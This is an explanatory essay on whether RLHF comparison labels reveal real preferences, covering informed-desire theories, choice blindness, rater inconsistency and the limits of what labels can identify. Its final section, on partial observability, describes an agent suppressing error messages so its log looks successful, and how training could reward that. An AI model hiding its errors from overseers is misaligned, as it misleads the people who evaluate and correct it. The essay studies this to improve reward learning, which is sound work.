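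In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach is unworkable, partly because some experiences change the person who has them. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to experience each as a first kiss, which is impossible after the first. Forgetting each experience before having the next, then recovering all the memories at the end, may not help, because the person who remembers everything may see things so differently that they can't judge what any one experience was like. A person's informed self may also give different advice at different times, and picking one time as the authority seems arbitrary. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises a related problem about choices that alter what we want. If someone would prefer being single once married, and being married once single, their preferences provide no stable standard for comparing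 the two lives.

Reflection on ordinary moral questions may not lead to a single answer either. Rawls acknowledged that even one person might have several reflective equilibria, depending on where they started and how their thinking went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports a study in which the order and framing of questions swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that people who know about such effects can correct for them.

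People may also diverge as they reflect. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of people who each start with a principle and test it against one case after another. When a case conflicts with the principle, a simulated person can ignore their intuition about the case, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or accept a looser fit. The model guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but they tended to reach different ones, and could do so even when they had the same intuitions and starting principle. The simulated people never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that discussion brings real communities to agreement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that labelers would agree if they had more time. A developer who collected everyone's considered judgments might still have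 to combine conflicting ones.

These objections are serious for advice about whether to have children or leave a marriage, where the options would change the person choosing. They matter much less for most comparisons that labelers make, because people can discover that a dose is dangerous or a citation is invented without living through both options.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post that crazy88 co-wrote about a similar proposal for advanced AI, adds that a developer can make do with an estimate of a person's good that is usually close. By contrast, a philosopher who defines that good as the person's informed preference needs the definition to give a plausible answer in every case. The post suggests simulating several versions of a person who have reflected in different ways and letting them vote and bargain. That would produce a decision, but if the versions really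 disagree, the result depends partly on voting rules that the developer has to choose.

### Does the answer still speak for the person?

The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that a fully informed version of you might care about things you don't. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's work, gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The informed version of this person would need empathy to know how the friends feel. If the actual person has no empathy, it isn't clear why the informed version's wishes should count as their own. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

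Norlin replies that this objection applies only to accounts that require a person to know everything about the options, not to accounts that require only what the person is capable of knowing. D* has a limit of roughly this kind. In a comment on the blog post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another reason not to assume that more experience gives a person's judgment more authority. A heroin-addicted Yudkowsky would think heroin an excellent idea, but Yudkowsky doesn't consider that a reason to be given any.

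A simpler problem is that a fully informed user would have no use for an answer to almost any question people ask a chatbot. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would have no need to, because they would already know. Railton's version of the account avoids this problem by asking what the informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. Labelers should do something similar. After an hour of reading about black holes, a labeler may no longer notice that an explanation would confuse a beginner. They need the extra knowledge to check the explanation's accuracy, but have to set it aside when judging whether the explanation is clear.

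Another critic, David Enoch, asks why anyone who thinks that a person's good depends on their desires should want to improve those desires. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point. Sobel (2009) considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, despite the earlier criticisms. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, he replies to Enoch that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing as it is. This describes well the labeler who chooses an answer with an invented citation but wanted an answer with a real one.

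Developers often don't need to settle this dispute when they use hired labelers. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on what labelers want, so improving their judgment just makes their labels more accurate. The dispute matters more when users choose for themselves on questions of taste.

### When it makes sense not to check

Another objection is that people's actual choices aren't mistakes, even though they would choose differently after careful thought. Under rational inattention, a person who skips a check that wasn't worth the effort has done nothing wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) takes this approach, giving a set of linear inequalities that hold exactly when someone's actions are consistent with the best possible trade-off between accuracy and the cost of attention. An analyst uses these inequalities to reconstruct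 both the person's utility and that cost.

Suppose a shopper choosing between two phone chargers likes the look of one. There is a 5% chance that it is faulty, in which case replacing it will cost $20. Reading the reviews would reveal any fault but would take time worth $5. Checking would save only $1 on average, so the shopper is right to skip it, even though one time in twenty the charger will be faulty and the shopper would have been better off with the other one.

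A reward model scores the chargers, not the shopper's decision about whether to read reviews. Skipping the reviews saves the same $5 whichever charger the shopper buys, so the saving is no reason to score one above the other. Xing's definitions likewise include the cost of information in the labeler's problem, where it affects how carefully the labeler checks, but not in R*. Ludwig and colleagues also separate the standard from the effort of reflection, and they leave designers to decide how much reflection is worthwhile, since an algorithm can do some of it for the person.

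### Labelers pay for attention and users live with the result

The shopper who skips a check has to live with any fault it would have caught, but when a hired labeler skips one, the harm falls on other people. Suppose checking a legal citation takes a labeler twenty minutes, in which they could have earned $10 from other piecework. If they skip the check and choose the answer with the invented case, they lose nothing. But if the reward model then leads the chatbot to give similar answers to 10,000 users, and 1% of them lose $500 each as a result, users lose $50,000 in total. It would be strange to count the labeler's $10 saving in favor of the invented citation, since no user receives any of it.

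The labeler's time still matters, but the developer should account for it in the labeling budget rather than in the target. A developer can reasonably pay for careful checks of legal and medical answers and accept quick labels for restaurant recommendations. The quick labels are a cheaper, less accurate estimate of the same target. If the developer instead defined the target as whatever hurried labelers choose, quick labels would be accurate by definition, and the developer would never have a reason to pay for better ones.

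The target should count the effort users spend reading and checking an answer, unlike the effort labelers spend judging it. If an extra paragraph is worth 50 cents to a user but takes a dollar's worth of time to read, the answer is better without it. An answer that links to its sources is worth more because the user can check it quickly. Telling labelers to ignore effort altogether would therefore be a mistake, and would probably produce exhaustive answers that few people want to read. But a labeler who rejects a long answer may be thinking of the user's time or of their own, and the label doesn't show which.

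The division is also less clear when users do the labeling. A user who clicks on one of two replies to their own question has to do any checking themselves and bears the consequences of the answer. But if the company trains on that click, the click also affects what the chatbot tells other people. A quick click can be sensible for the user and still mislead the company about what would serve everyone else.

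Slower judgment is not always better. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes by a lot, in predictable settings where people have had plenty of practice. An experienced editor may judge a sentence more accurately at first reading than after an hour of analysis. The quick reaction to a joke is most of what matters, because users will hear it only once and won't study it. When people carefully judge outputs like these, they should give weight to their first impression.

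Where careful checking does help, developers can make it easier. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with people teaching robots. Its method selects comparisons that bear on the features the robot is still uncertain about, and explains to the person which features to attend to. In a user study, the better selection and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended reward, and each made the other more effective. This eases the conflict between labelers and users, since a labeler who knows where to look loses less time by checking. But the system has to identify which features need attention. A robot can track its uncertainty about a list of known features, whereas a chatbot's developer may not know that anything in the dosage table is wrong.

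## The case that there may be no underlying preference to recover

Helping labelers attend to the right features makes sense only if some features are the right ones. When an answer gives a wrong dose, labelers clearly should notice it. But some economists and AI researchers argue that on many questions people build a preference as they choose, out of whatever they happen to notice. If they are right, a developer who asks what labelers really preferred on those questions is looking for something that never existed, and even a good model of attention can't recover it.

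### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize preference purification, a term they take from Hausman. An economist who purifies preferences treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and uses the result to measure welfare.

Researchers gave students coffee mugs and asked how much money they would accept to give them back. The median was $7.12. Other students, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Everyone could leave with either a mug or cash, so the only difference was whether they thought of losing a mug or gaining one. That difference is a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and an economist would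 need to know which to correct the mistake.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each person has some way of reasoning that would settle such questions if nothing interfered. They call the person imagined this way the inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent decision maker trapped in a psychological shell that causes errors. No economist believes this literally. Their objection is that economists describe the shell in detail but never explain how the agent inside reasons. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it requires preferences to be consistent without explaining where they come from.

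Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, whose choices in a cafeteria depend on how prominently the staff display each dish. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He could know everything about a cream cake and still want it more when it is right in front of him, so his chance of choosing it could still depend on where it sits on the counter. The usual argument for nudges relies on the assumption that it would not. A labeler could likewise know everything about two condolence messages and prefer whichever came first.

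Infante and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the argument. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks of them. There is no such ranking for mugs or snacks. A medical answer with the wrong dose is much more like the expensive tariff than the mug, so the argument only slightly weakens the case for deliberative reward as a target for factual errors. It is a much stronger objection where labelers judge tone, taste or contested values.

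### Is there a correct way to divide attention?

Sugden applies the argument to attention in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015). He discusses an experiment in which office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Hungry people pay more attention to how filling a snack is and less to how healthy it is.

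To call the afternoon choice a mistake, we would have to know how much attention health deserves. Giving every attribute equal attention doesn't work, because the answer depends on how we count attributes. If the attributes are taste, energy and health, health gets a third of the attention, but if we count slimness separately from health, the two together get half. We also can't define the correct division of attention as the one that reveals a person's true preferences, because we wanted to use correct attention to define true preferences.

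Economists who model attention usually pick one way of dividing it and call that rational. Sugden examines a model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer in which shoppers give extra weight to whichever attribute stands out. Suppose a shopper rates a French wine 9 for quality and an Austrian wine 6. In a supermarket they cost $20 and $10. The French wine is 1.5 times as good but twice as expensive, so price stands out and the shopper chooses the Austrian. In a restaurant they cost $50 and $40. The price ratio is now only 1.25, so quality stands out and the shopper chooses the French. In the model, both effects are distortions of a rational preference that weighs price and quality in a fixed way. But adding $30 to both prices doesn't change which wine that preference favors, so the switch is explained by the change in attention, whichever wine the shopper "rationally" prefers.

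More time to think may not help either. The psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend describe deliberation as attention moving between possibilities until a person favors one option strongly enough to choose it. Sugden applies this to Jane, who is deciding whether to rent a house or buy one, which pays off if prices rise. Suppose that over a long deliberation she would picture a rise 60% of the time and a fall 40% of the time. She would then tend to choose whichever option is best if a rise has a 60% chance, but her habits of attention don't make the chance 60%. Thinking longer would make her choice more predictable but no more correct.

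In these examples, attention determines both which facts people notice and how much weight they give to facts they already know. Full attention is easy to define for noticing, where it means the labeler knows what dose each answer recommends, but not for weighting, because giving more weight to warmth means giving less to everything else. Xing's definition of deliberative reward partly avoids this problem by relying on the intended criterion. If the instructions put accuracy ahead of tone, labelers have a correct way to weigh the two, but only because the developer chose it. If the instructions just ask for the better answer, the deliberative reward of a warm reply and a severe one may have no definite value.

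### Bernheim's defense

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to criticisms that Sugden had developed in his book *The Community of Advantage*. Bernheim's method doesn't need a hidden, consistent preference. It discards choices by people who misunderstood the options, and P* can then leave options unranked where the remaining choices conflict. If both mug valuations came from the same well-informed student, Bernheim would conclude that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to that student.

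Sugden called this kind of guidance "rather unhelpful" in his book. Bernheim replies that a range can be enough to choose a policy, and reports that Sugden has since expressed regret for the remark. Bernheim also refuses to treat weakness of will as a mistake. He argues that someone who eats cake after resolving not to is still expressing a preference, and that an economist who calls that preference false is disagreeing with the person's aims.

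*On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) also concludes that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by basing it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on a process of reasoning. This removes the need for an inner agent, but consistency alone doesn't determine what the mug is worth, since a student could value it consistently at either price.

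Bernheim's defense answers the charge that he assumes a complete set of hidden preferences, but it doesn't fully answer Sugden's question about attention. Bernheim and Rangel say the visitor who looks the wrong way in London makes a mistake because the visitor knows a relevant fact but doesn't think of it. The hungry office worker also knows that apples are healthier and may not think of it. A comprehension question wouldn't reveal any misunderstanding, because the worker would answer correctly. Bernheim could accept both snack choices and leave the snacks unranked, or he could say that the hungry worker misunderstood the options. For the second, he would need a standard for how vividly people must think about health, and Sugden says nobody has one.

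### Labelers who don't notice a swapped answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly labelers hold to their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. In four of the 20 trials, it was the answer they had rejected.

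One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer as the participant's choice, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps at the time, while Wu's participants noticed 9%.

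| Participant's explanation after a swap | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gives reasons that fit the answer they chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gives reasons that fit the answer they rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The explanations suggest that this result doesn't mean labelers had no preference 91% of the time. In 87 of 129 participants' explanations (67%), leaving out the vague ones, participants either objected to the swap or gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Many people who didn't object evidently still remembered something they had liked about the answer they chose. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have gone along with what the page told them.

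The swap also came after the choice, so in ordinary labeling the developer would already have recorded the answer the labeler chose. The experiment does show that a labeler's explanation can be poor evidence of why they chose as they did. Another of Wu's findings gives more reason to worry about the labels themselves. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would produce 50%. But they might have disagreed because they missed something, because the answers were about equally good, or because their tastes differed.

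Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some of the labels. For the smaller of two models, flipping about 16% of labels halved the average difference in score between chosen and rejected answers. A coin toss would match the original label half the time, so this is roughly the effect of replacing a third of the labels with coin tosses. Accuracy, the usual test, fell by only 4.5 percentage points even with 30% of labels flipped. A developer could therefore fail to notice that many labels have no preference behind them.

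### Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects labeling to sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the person has no opinion but answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is a real judgment, but the person forms it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind and might form a different one tomorrow.

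Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where someone's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

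This breakdown is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude if they thought nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. Greetings counted because the researchers couldn't imagine a preference about them. They also examined only cases where scores had changed, so 57% is not an estimate of the share of all labels that are non-attitudes. If nobody cares how a chatbot returns a greeting, a developer loses little by scoring the possible replies equally.

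A second dataset, PluriHarms, covers more serious material. 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 17% of comparisons, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

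But the two versions used different technical terms, and a person who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily miss the danger in one of them. Large differences were common for the reactor requests (24%) and for a pair about finding flaws in software (22%), but not for two simple questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). A lack of knowledge would explain this pattern at least as well as a lack of preference would. The comparison is not conclusive, because nearly everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which left little room for large differences.

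### What happened when inconsistent raters were removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the labels that a developer would train on. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median by consistency. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points toward more harmful.

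Both figures probably overstate the effect of removing the less consistent raters. According to the paper's appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. If the dataset has 150 requests, the 18.6% includes all 28 changes, and removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of labels. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' averages, and dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

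The measure of inconsistency raises a bigger problem. It doesn't compare a person's repeated ratings of one request. The researchers grouped requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if the same number of their ratings were drawn at random

Suppose one privacy request is for a company's public address and another is for a way to track an ex-partner's phone. A rater who gives them 5 and 95 has high variance within the theme, while a rater who gives both 90 has none. The measure can therefore penalize the rater who distinguishes between requests more carefully. This may also explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter, since someone who rates almost everything in a dangerous theme near 90 will look both strict and consistent.

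The experiment shows that a developer's choice of whose ratings to keep can change a substantial number of safety labels. It doesn't establish that the discarded ratings expressed no preference or that the remaining ones were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Inattention or no preference?

A label could reflect inattention (a small β), a close call (a small Δ*), or the absence of any underlying preference, in which case Δ* is undefined. In all three cases, the labeler may choose according to order, wording or habit, and might not notice a swapped answer. A labeler who read carefully and had a clear preference might also miss the swap after forgetting which answer was which.

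Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all their results, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. These criteria exclude people who weren't reading at all, but not a labeler who reads every word and still misses the significance of a technical term.

Ludwig and colleagues' test of whether people change their minds when given more information could help separate these explanations. If people have no settled preference, order and wording should keep swaying them even when they know all the facts. Neither study gave people the relevant facts and asked them again, so the evidence that some labels carry little information is much stronger than the evidence that no preference lies behind them.

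Preferences are most likely to be constructed in cases like the Kanye West reply. Readers may find it balanced if they are thinking about fairness and evasive if they are thinking about usefulness. The reply is short and contains no hidden error, so more careful reading probably wouldn't settle which reaction is right.

### Valuing opportunity instead of preference

Sugden proposes asking what people are free to choose instead of which outcome they prefer. Under his opportunity criterion, having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their choices are consistent. An economist can say that a market where students can buy and sell mugs gives them more opportunity without deciding what a mug is really worth to them. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends the view that opportunity comes before welfare in judging economic arrangements.

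One objection to the opportunity criterion is that people sometimes want fewer options. The owner of the smart pantry kept only small bags of Doritos in the house for this reason. Christian Schubert argues that people may limit their future opportunities to develop as they wish. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replies that the criterion is compatible with self-development and that wishes for self-constraint are less common than Schubert suggests. *Taking psychology seriously* argues that the criterion is a step in the right direction but still draws too little on psychology.

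For a chatbot, the criterion would favor letting users set the tone, ask for alternative answers and switch easily to another system. The novelist could then get warm comments one day and severe ones the next, without the developer having to decide which the novelist truly prefers. But the chatbot still has to give a first answer, and the criterion doesn't rank the possible answers. A choice among five medical answers also doesn't help a user who can't tell which one gives the wrong dose. The criterion is therefore more useful for designing the product than for training the reward model.

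### Standards that fit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that people construct preferences, but think they construct them from reasons and values they really hold. They suggest modeling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. But someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may value both security and political freedom and still be unable to rank the two options, which a single reward score would hide.

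They propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate and agree on its standards. This would be a considerable change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

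Following the proposal, the developer of a tax assistant might ask labelers whether an answer applies the law correctly and states any doubt, instead of asking which answer they prefer. The standard would specify what labelers should look for and what should count most, so nobody would have to assume that labelers already had the right weights in mind. It could also prevent the problem of the travel company telling labelers to favor its own hotels, because travelers would have a say in the standard.

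A labeler with limited attention can still overlook a breach of the tax code as easily as a wrong dose, but this is now a problem of accuracy, which a developer can reduce by having an expert check the answer. Standards help less when they conflict. A rule that an assistant should be honest and kind doesn't settle how severe to be with the novelist. The people negotiating the rules may also construct their judgments on the spot, and the wording of a proposed rule could sway them just as wording may have swayed the people rating harm. They can at least argue about a written rule and revise it, which is much harder with preferences spread across thousands of labels.

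## What comparison labels alone can identify

Suppose labelers have a settled view of which answer is better, based on their own preferences or a written standard, but sometimes choose the other answer because they missed something. Suppose also that a developer has enough comparisons to know exactly how often labelers choose each answer over every other. Could the developer work out the labelers' view from these frequencies? This is a question of identification, that is, whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine an unknown quantity.

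Unlimited comparison labels are enough to learn how people choose, and therefore to predict their choices. Learning the preference behind those choices, or the judgment labelers would reach after careful thought, requires separating deliberative reward from attention and defaults, which no number of labels can do without further assumptions.

### Why any reward fits the same labels

In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing output i over output j are

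ℓ(i, j) = η(i, j) + β(i, j) · [R*(i) − R*(j)]

The developer knows ℓ and wants R*. Take any rewards v at all, even random numbers, and any multipliers β that aren't negative. Then define the default terms as

η(i, j) = ℓ(i, j) − β(i, j) · [v(i) − v(j)]

When we substitute these defaults into the model, with v in place of R*, the terms containing β cancel and leave ℓ(i, j) for every pair. The random rewards therefore predict the same choices as the true ones, which completes the proof.

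For example, suppose 70% of labelers choose A over B, so that the log odds are about 0.85. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Δ* (A minus B) | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better, and labelers can see it | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| A is far better, but the difference is hard to see | 8.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The two are equally good, and A has the more familiar format | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
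| B is far better, but A's format wins labelers over | −4 | 0.5 | 2.85 |

Comparing more pairs widens the gap between knowns and unknowns, because each new pair adds one known number, its log odds, and two unknown ones, its multiplier and its default. With ten outputs, which form 45 pairs, the developer would have to find 9 differences in reward, 45 multipliers and 45 defaults from only 45 log odds. Xing concludes that more labels, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior can't recover deliberative reward on their own.

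A more flexible reward model can add an ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers models that give each answer an average reward and a spread around it. Doubling every average and every spread changes none of the predicted choices. The paper shows that judging single answers against two fixed thresholds removes this ambiguity. But these judgments would not remove the effect of inattention, because a labeler who misses a wrong dose when comparing two answers can also miss it when judging one.

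### What remains when there are no defaults

A developer who assumes that η is zero for every pair can learn more from the labels. The model is then ℓ = βΔ*, and β can't be negative, so a majority for A means that A has the higher deliberative reward. The size of the difference is still unknown. If 70% choose A, the difference could be 0.1 with a β of 8.5, or 10 with a β of 0.085. The same is true of every pair separately, so any rewards that put the outputs in the right order fit all the data.

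A developer can find the best output from the order alone, but can't determine from it how strongly to discourage a dangerous dose compared with a dull summary.

Comparison labels can also partially test the assumption of no defaults. If majorities choose A over B, B over C and C over A, the rewards would have to satisfy v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A), which is impossible. So either some default is affecting the choices or the labelers don't share a single deliberative reward.

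Because labelers are known to favor long answers, a developer might more plausibly assume that defaults stay within some limit b in either direction than that they are zero. If ℓ is greater than b, then βΔ* = ℓ − η must be positive, so the labels still identify the better output. With b = 0.5, this works for any split more uneven than about 62% to 38%. In the earlier example, where the longer answer gave the wrong dose, the log odds were −0.3, so the developer would draw no conclusion. That is better than confidently ranking the dangerous answer first, but it leaves the kind of pair that matters most undecided.

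### Why an even split may carry no information

When labelers split evenly and there are no defaults, βΔ* is zero, so either the outputs are equally good or labelers can't see the difference, however large it is.

This conflicts with a common rule for choosing which pairs to label. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, a label says most about the difference in reward when the outcome is close to 50–50, so it makes sense to spend the budget on close contests. Xing shows that the rule confuses two quantities. One is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label is and reaches its maximum of one bit for a fair coin toss. The other is the mutual information between the label and Δ*, which measures how much the label reveals about the difference in reward. When β is small, the mutual information is approximately

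½ · σ(η) · (1 − σ(η)) · β² · (variance of Δ*)

where the variance reflects the developer's uncertainty before seeing the label. Suppose there is no default and Δ* is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The developer then expects a 50–50 outcome whatever β is, and the label always has one bit of entropy. But it carries about 0.16 bits of information about Δ* when β = 1, about 0.002 bits when β = 0.1, and none when β = 0. A system that sends labelers the pairs on which they disagree most could therefore spend much of its budget on pairs that nobody can judge.

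### How many labels it takes to find the better output

Even when labels carry information, learning from them is slow if attention is weak. Xing considers an easy version of the problem, in which the developer knows β, there is no default, and the gap is either δ or −δ. The developer only has to decide which, with an error rate of at most α in either case.

Let a = βδ. Labelers choose the first output with probability σ(a) if the gap is δ, and σ(−a) if it is −δ. The KL divergence between these two distributions is a · tanh(a/2), which is at most a²/2. For n independent labels, the divergence is n times as large.

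A test that meets the target concludes "δ" at least 1 − α of the time when that is true, and at most α of the time when it is false. So the two cases must give some set of results probabilities that differ by at least 1 − 2α. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this difference can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence. Therefore

1 − 2α ≤ √(nβ²δ²/4)

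and solving for n gives

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For δ = 1 and α = 0.05, the numerator is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. Dividing by β² gives the minimum number of labels, shown in the middle column below. This minimum is necessary but not sufficient, so the last column shows how many labels a majority vote needs to reach the same error rate. No test does better than a majority vote in this problem.

| β | Minimum from the bound | Labels a majority vote needs |
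|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 324 | about 1,080 |
| 0.05 | 1,296 | about 4,330 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Reducing attention to a tenth multiplies the number of labels needed by about a hundred. This is a strong argument for careful labeling. Suppose a labeler has β = 0.1 when spending 30 seconds on a comparison and β = 1 when spending 20 minutes. The careful label takes 40 times as long but replaces about a hundred hurried ones.

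Choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't get around the limit. Xing proves a similar bound for a developer who is deciding among many possible reward functions and picks each comparison based on earlier answers. The limit depends on the total information labelers can provide given their limited attention, and choosing pairs cleverly helps only if it includes pairs that labelers can judge.

These counts all assume there is no default. With β = 0.1 and a true gap of 1, an unnoticed default of −0.2 would turn log odds of 0.1 into −0.1, and more labels would make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

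### Would watching everything a person does help?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to reveal their values. Labels record only a tiny part of that behavior, and richer data about it would still not be enough.

We can model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns the reward into behavior. If π is the person's complete behavior, then p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to infer R. Any reward function fits π perfectly when paired with a planner that produces π no matter what reward it receives, so behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

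Such a planner is absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They find that these three explanations are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing, and the planner always produces π.
- The person values doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
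- The person disvalues doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running the shortest program for any explanation that fits produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. So none of the three can be much longer than the simplest explanation. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

This part of the argument shows that absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but the simplest one might still be true. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, because a realistic account of human bias has to contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behavior is also very complicated, so even a long explanation could be the shortest one that reproduces it.

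A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner and reward that fit the behavior, there is another pair with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This pair produces the same behavior, and its program is about the same length. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, and two opposite aims could explain the call. She may want to win money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his cards are better because he seems confident.

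Xing's model excludes this reversal by requiring β to be nonnegative, which means assuming that labelers don't reliably pick the output they would judge worse. The assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

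*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about someone more ordinary than these planners, a person who tries several options repeatedly and learns from the results but sometimes misperceives them. Suppose an option works half the time, and the person mistakes 30% of its failures for successes. They will think it works 65% of the time. However long an observer watches, their choices will follow exactly the same probabilities as those of someone who perceives results accurately and whose option works 65% of the time.

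The result holds only if the observer sees nothing but the two people's choices, because an observer who also knew the true success rate could tell them apart. It also assumes a fixed rate of misperception. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more heavily the more they already trust an option.

### When labelers can't see everything that happened

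Even attentive labelers can miss evidence that isn't on their screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies labelers who see only part of what an AI system did, form beliefs about the rest, and choose according to the value they expect. Apart from random errors, these labelers reason well from what they see.

In one example, an AI agent installs software and labelers read its log. The agent can run the installation normally or add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way. Suppose labelers who see a successful log think there is a 20% chance that the agent used the suppressing command, and suppose that success is really worth 5 in both cases. Their choices reveal only the average:

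0.8 · R(normal) + 0.2 · R(suppressed) = 5

Values of 5 and 5 and values of 1 and 21 both fit the comparison labels. A developer who trained on the second pair would reward the agent for hiding its errors. This could happen even if the developer had unlimited labels and knew exactly what labelers believed.

In general, let the vector G contain the true value of each possible sequence of events, and let the matrix B contain the probabilities that labelers assign to each sequence after seeing each log. Their choices reveal BG, the expected value of each log, up to an added constant. The choices can't distinguish G from G + G′ if BG′ = 0. Lang and colleagues also assume that the value of a sequence is the sum of rewards for its individual states, which excludes any G′ that isn't such a sum. They call the remaining possibilities for G′ the ambiguity.

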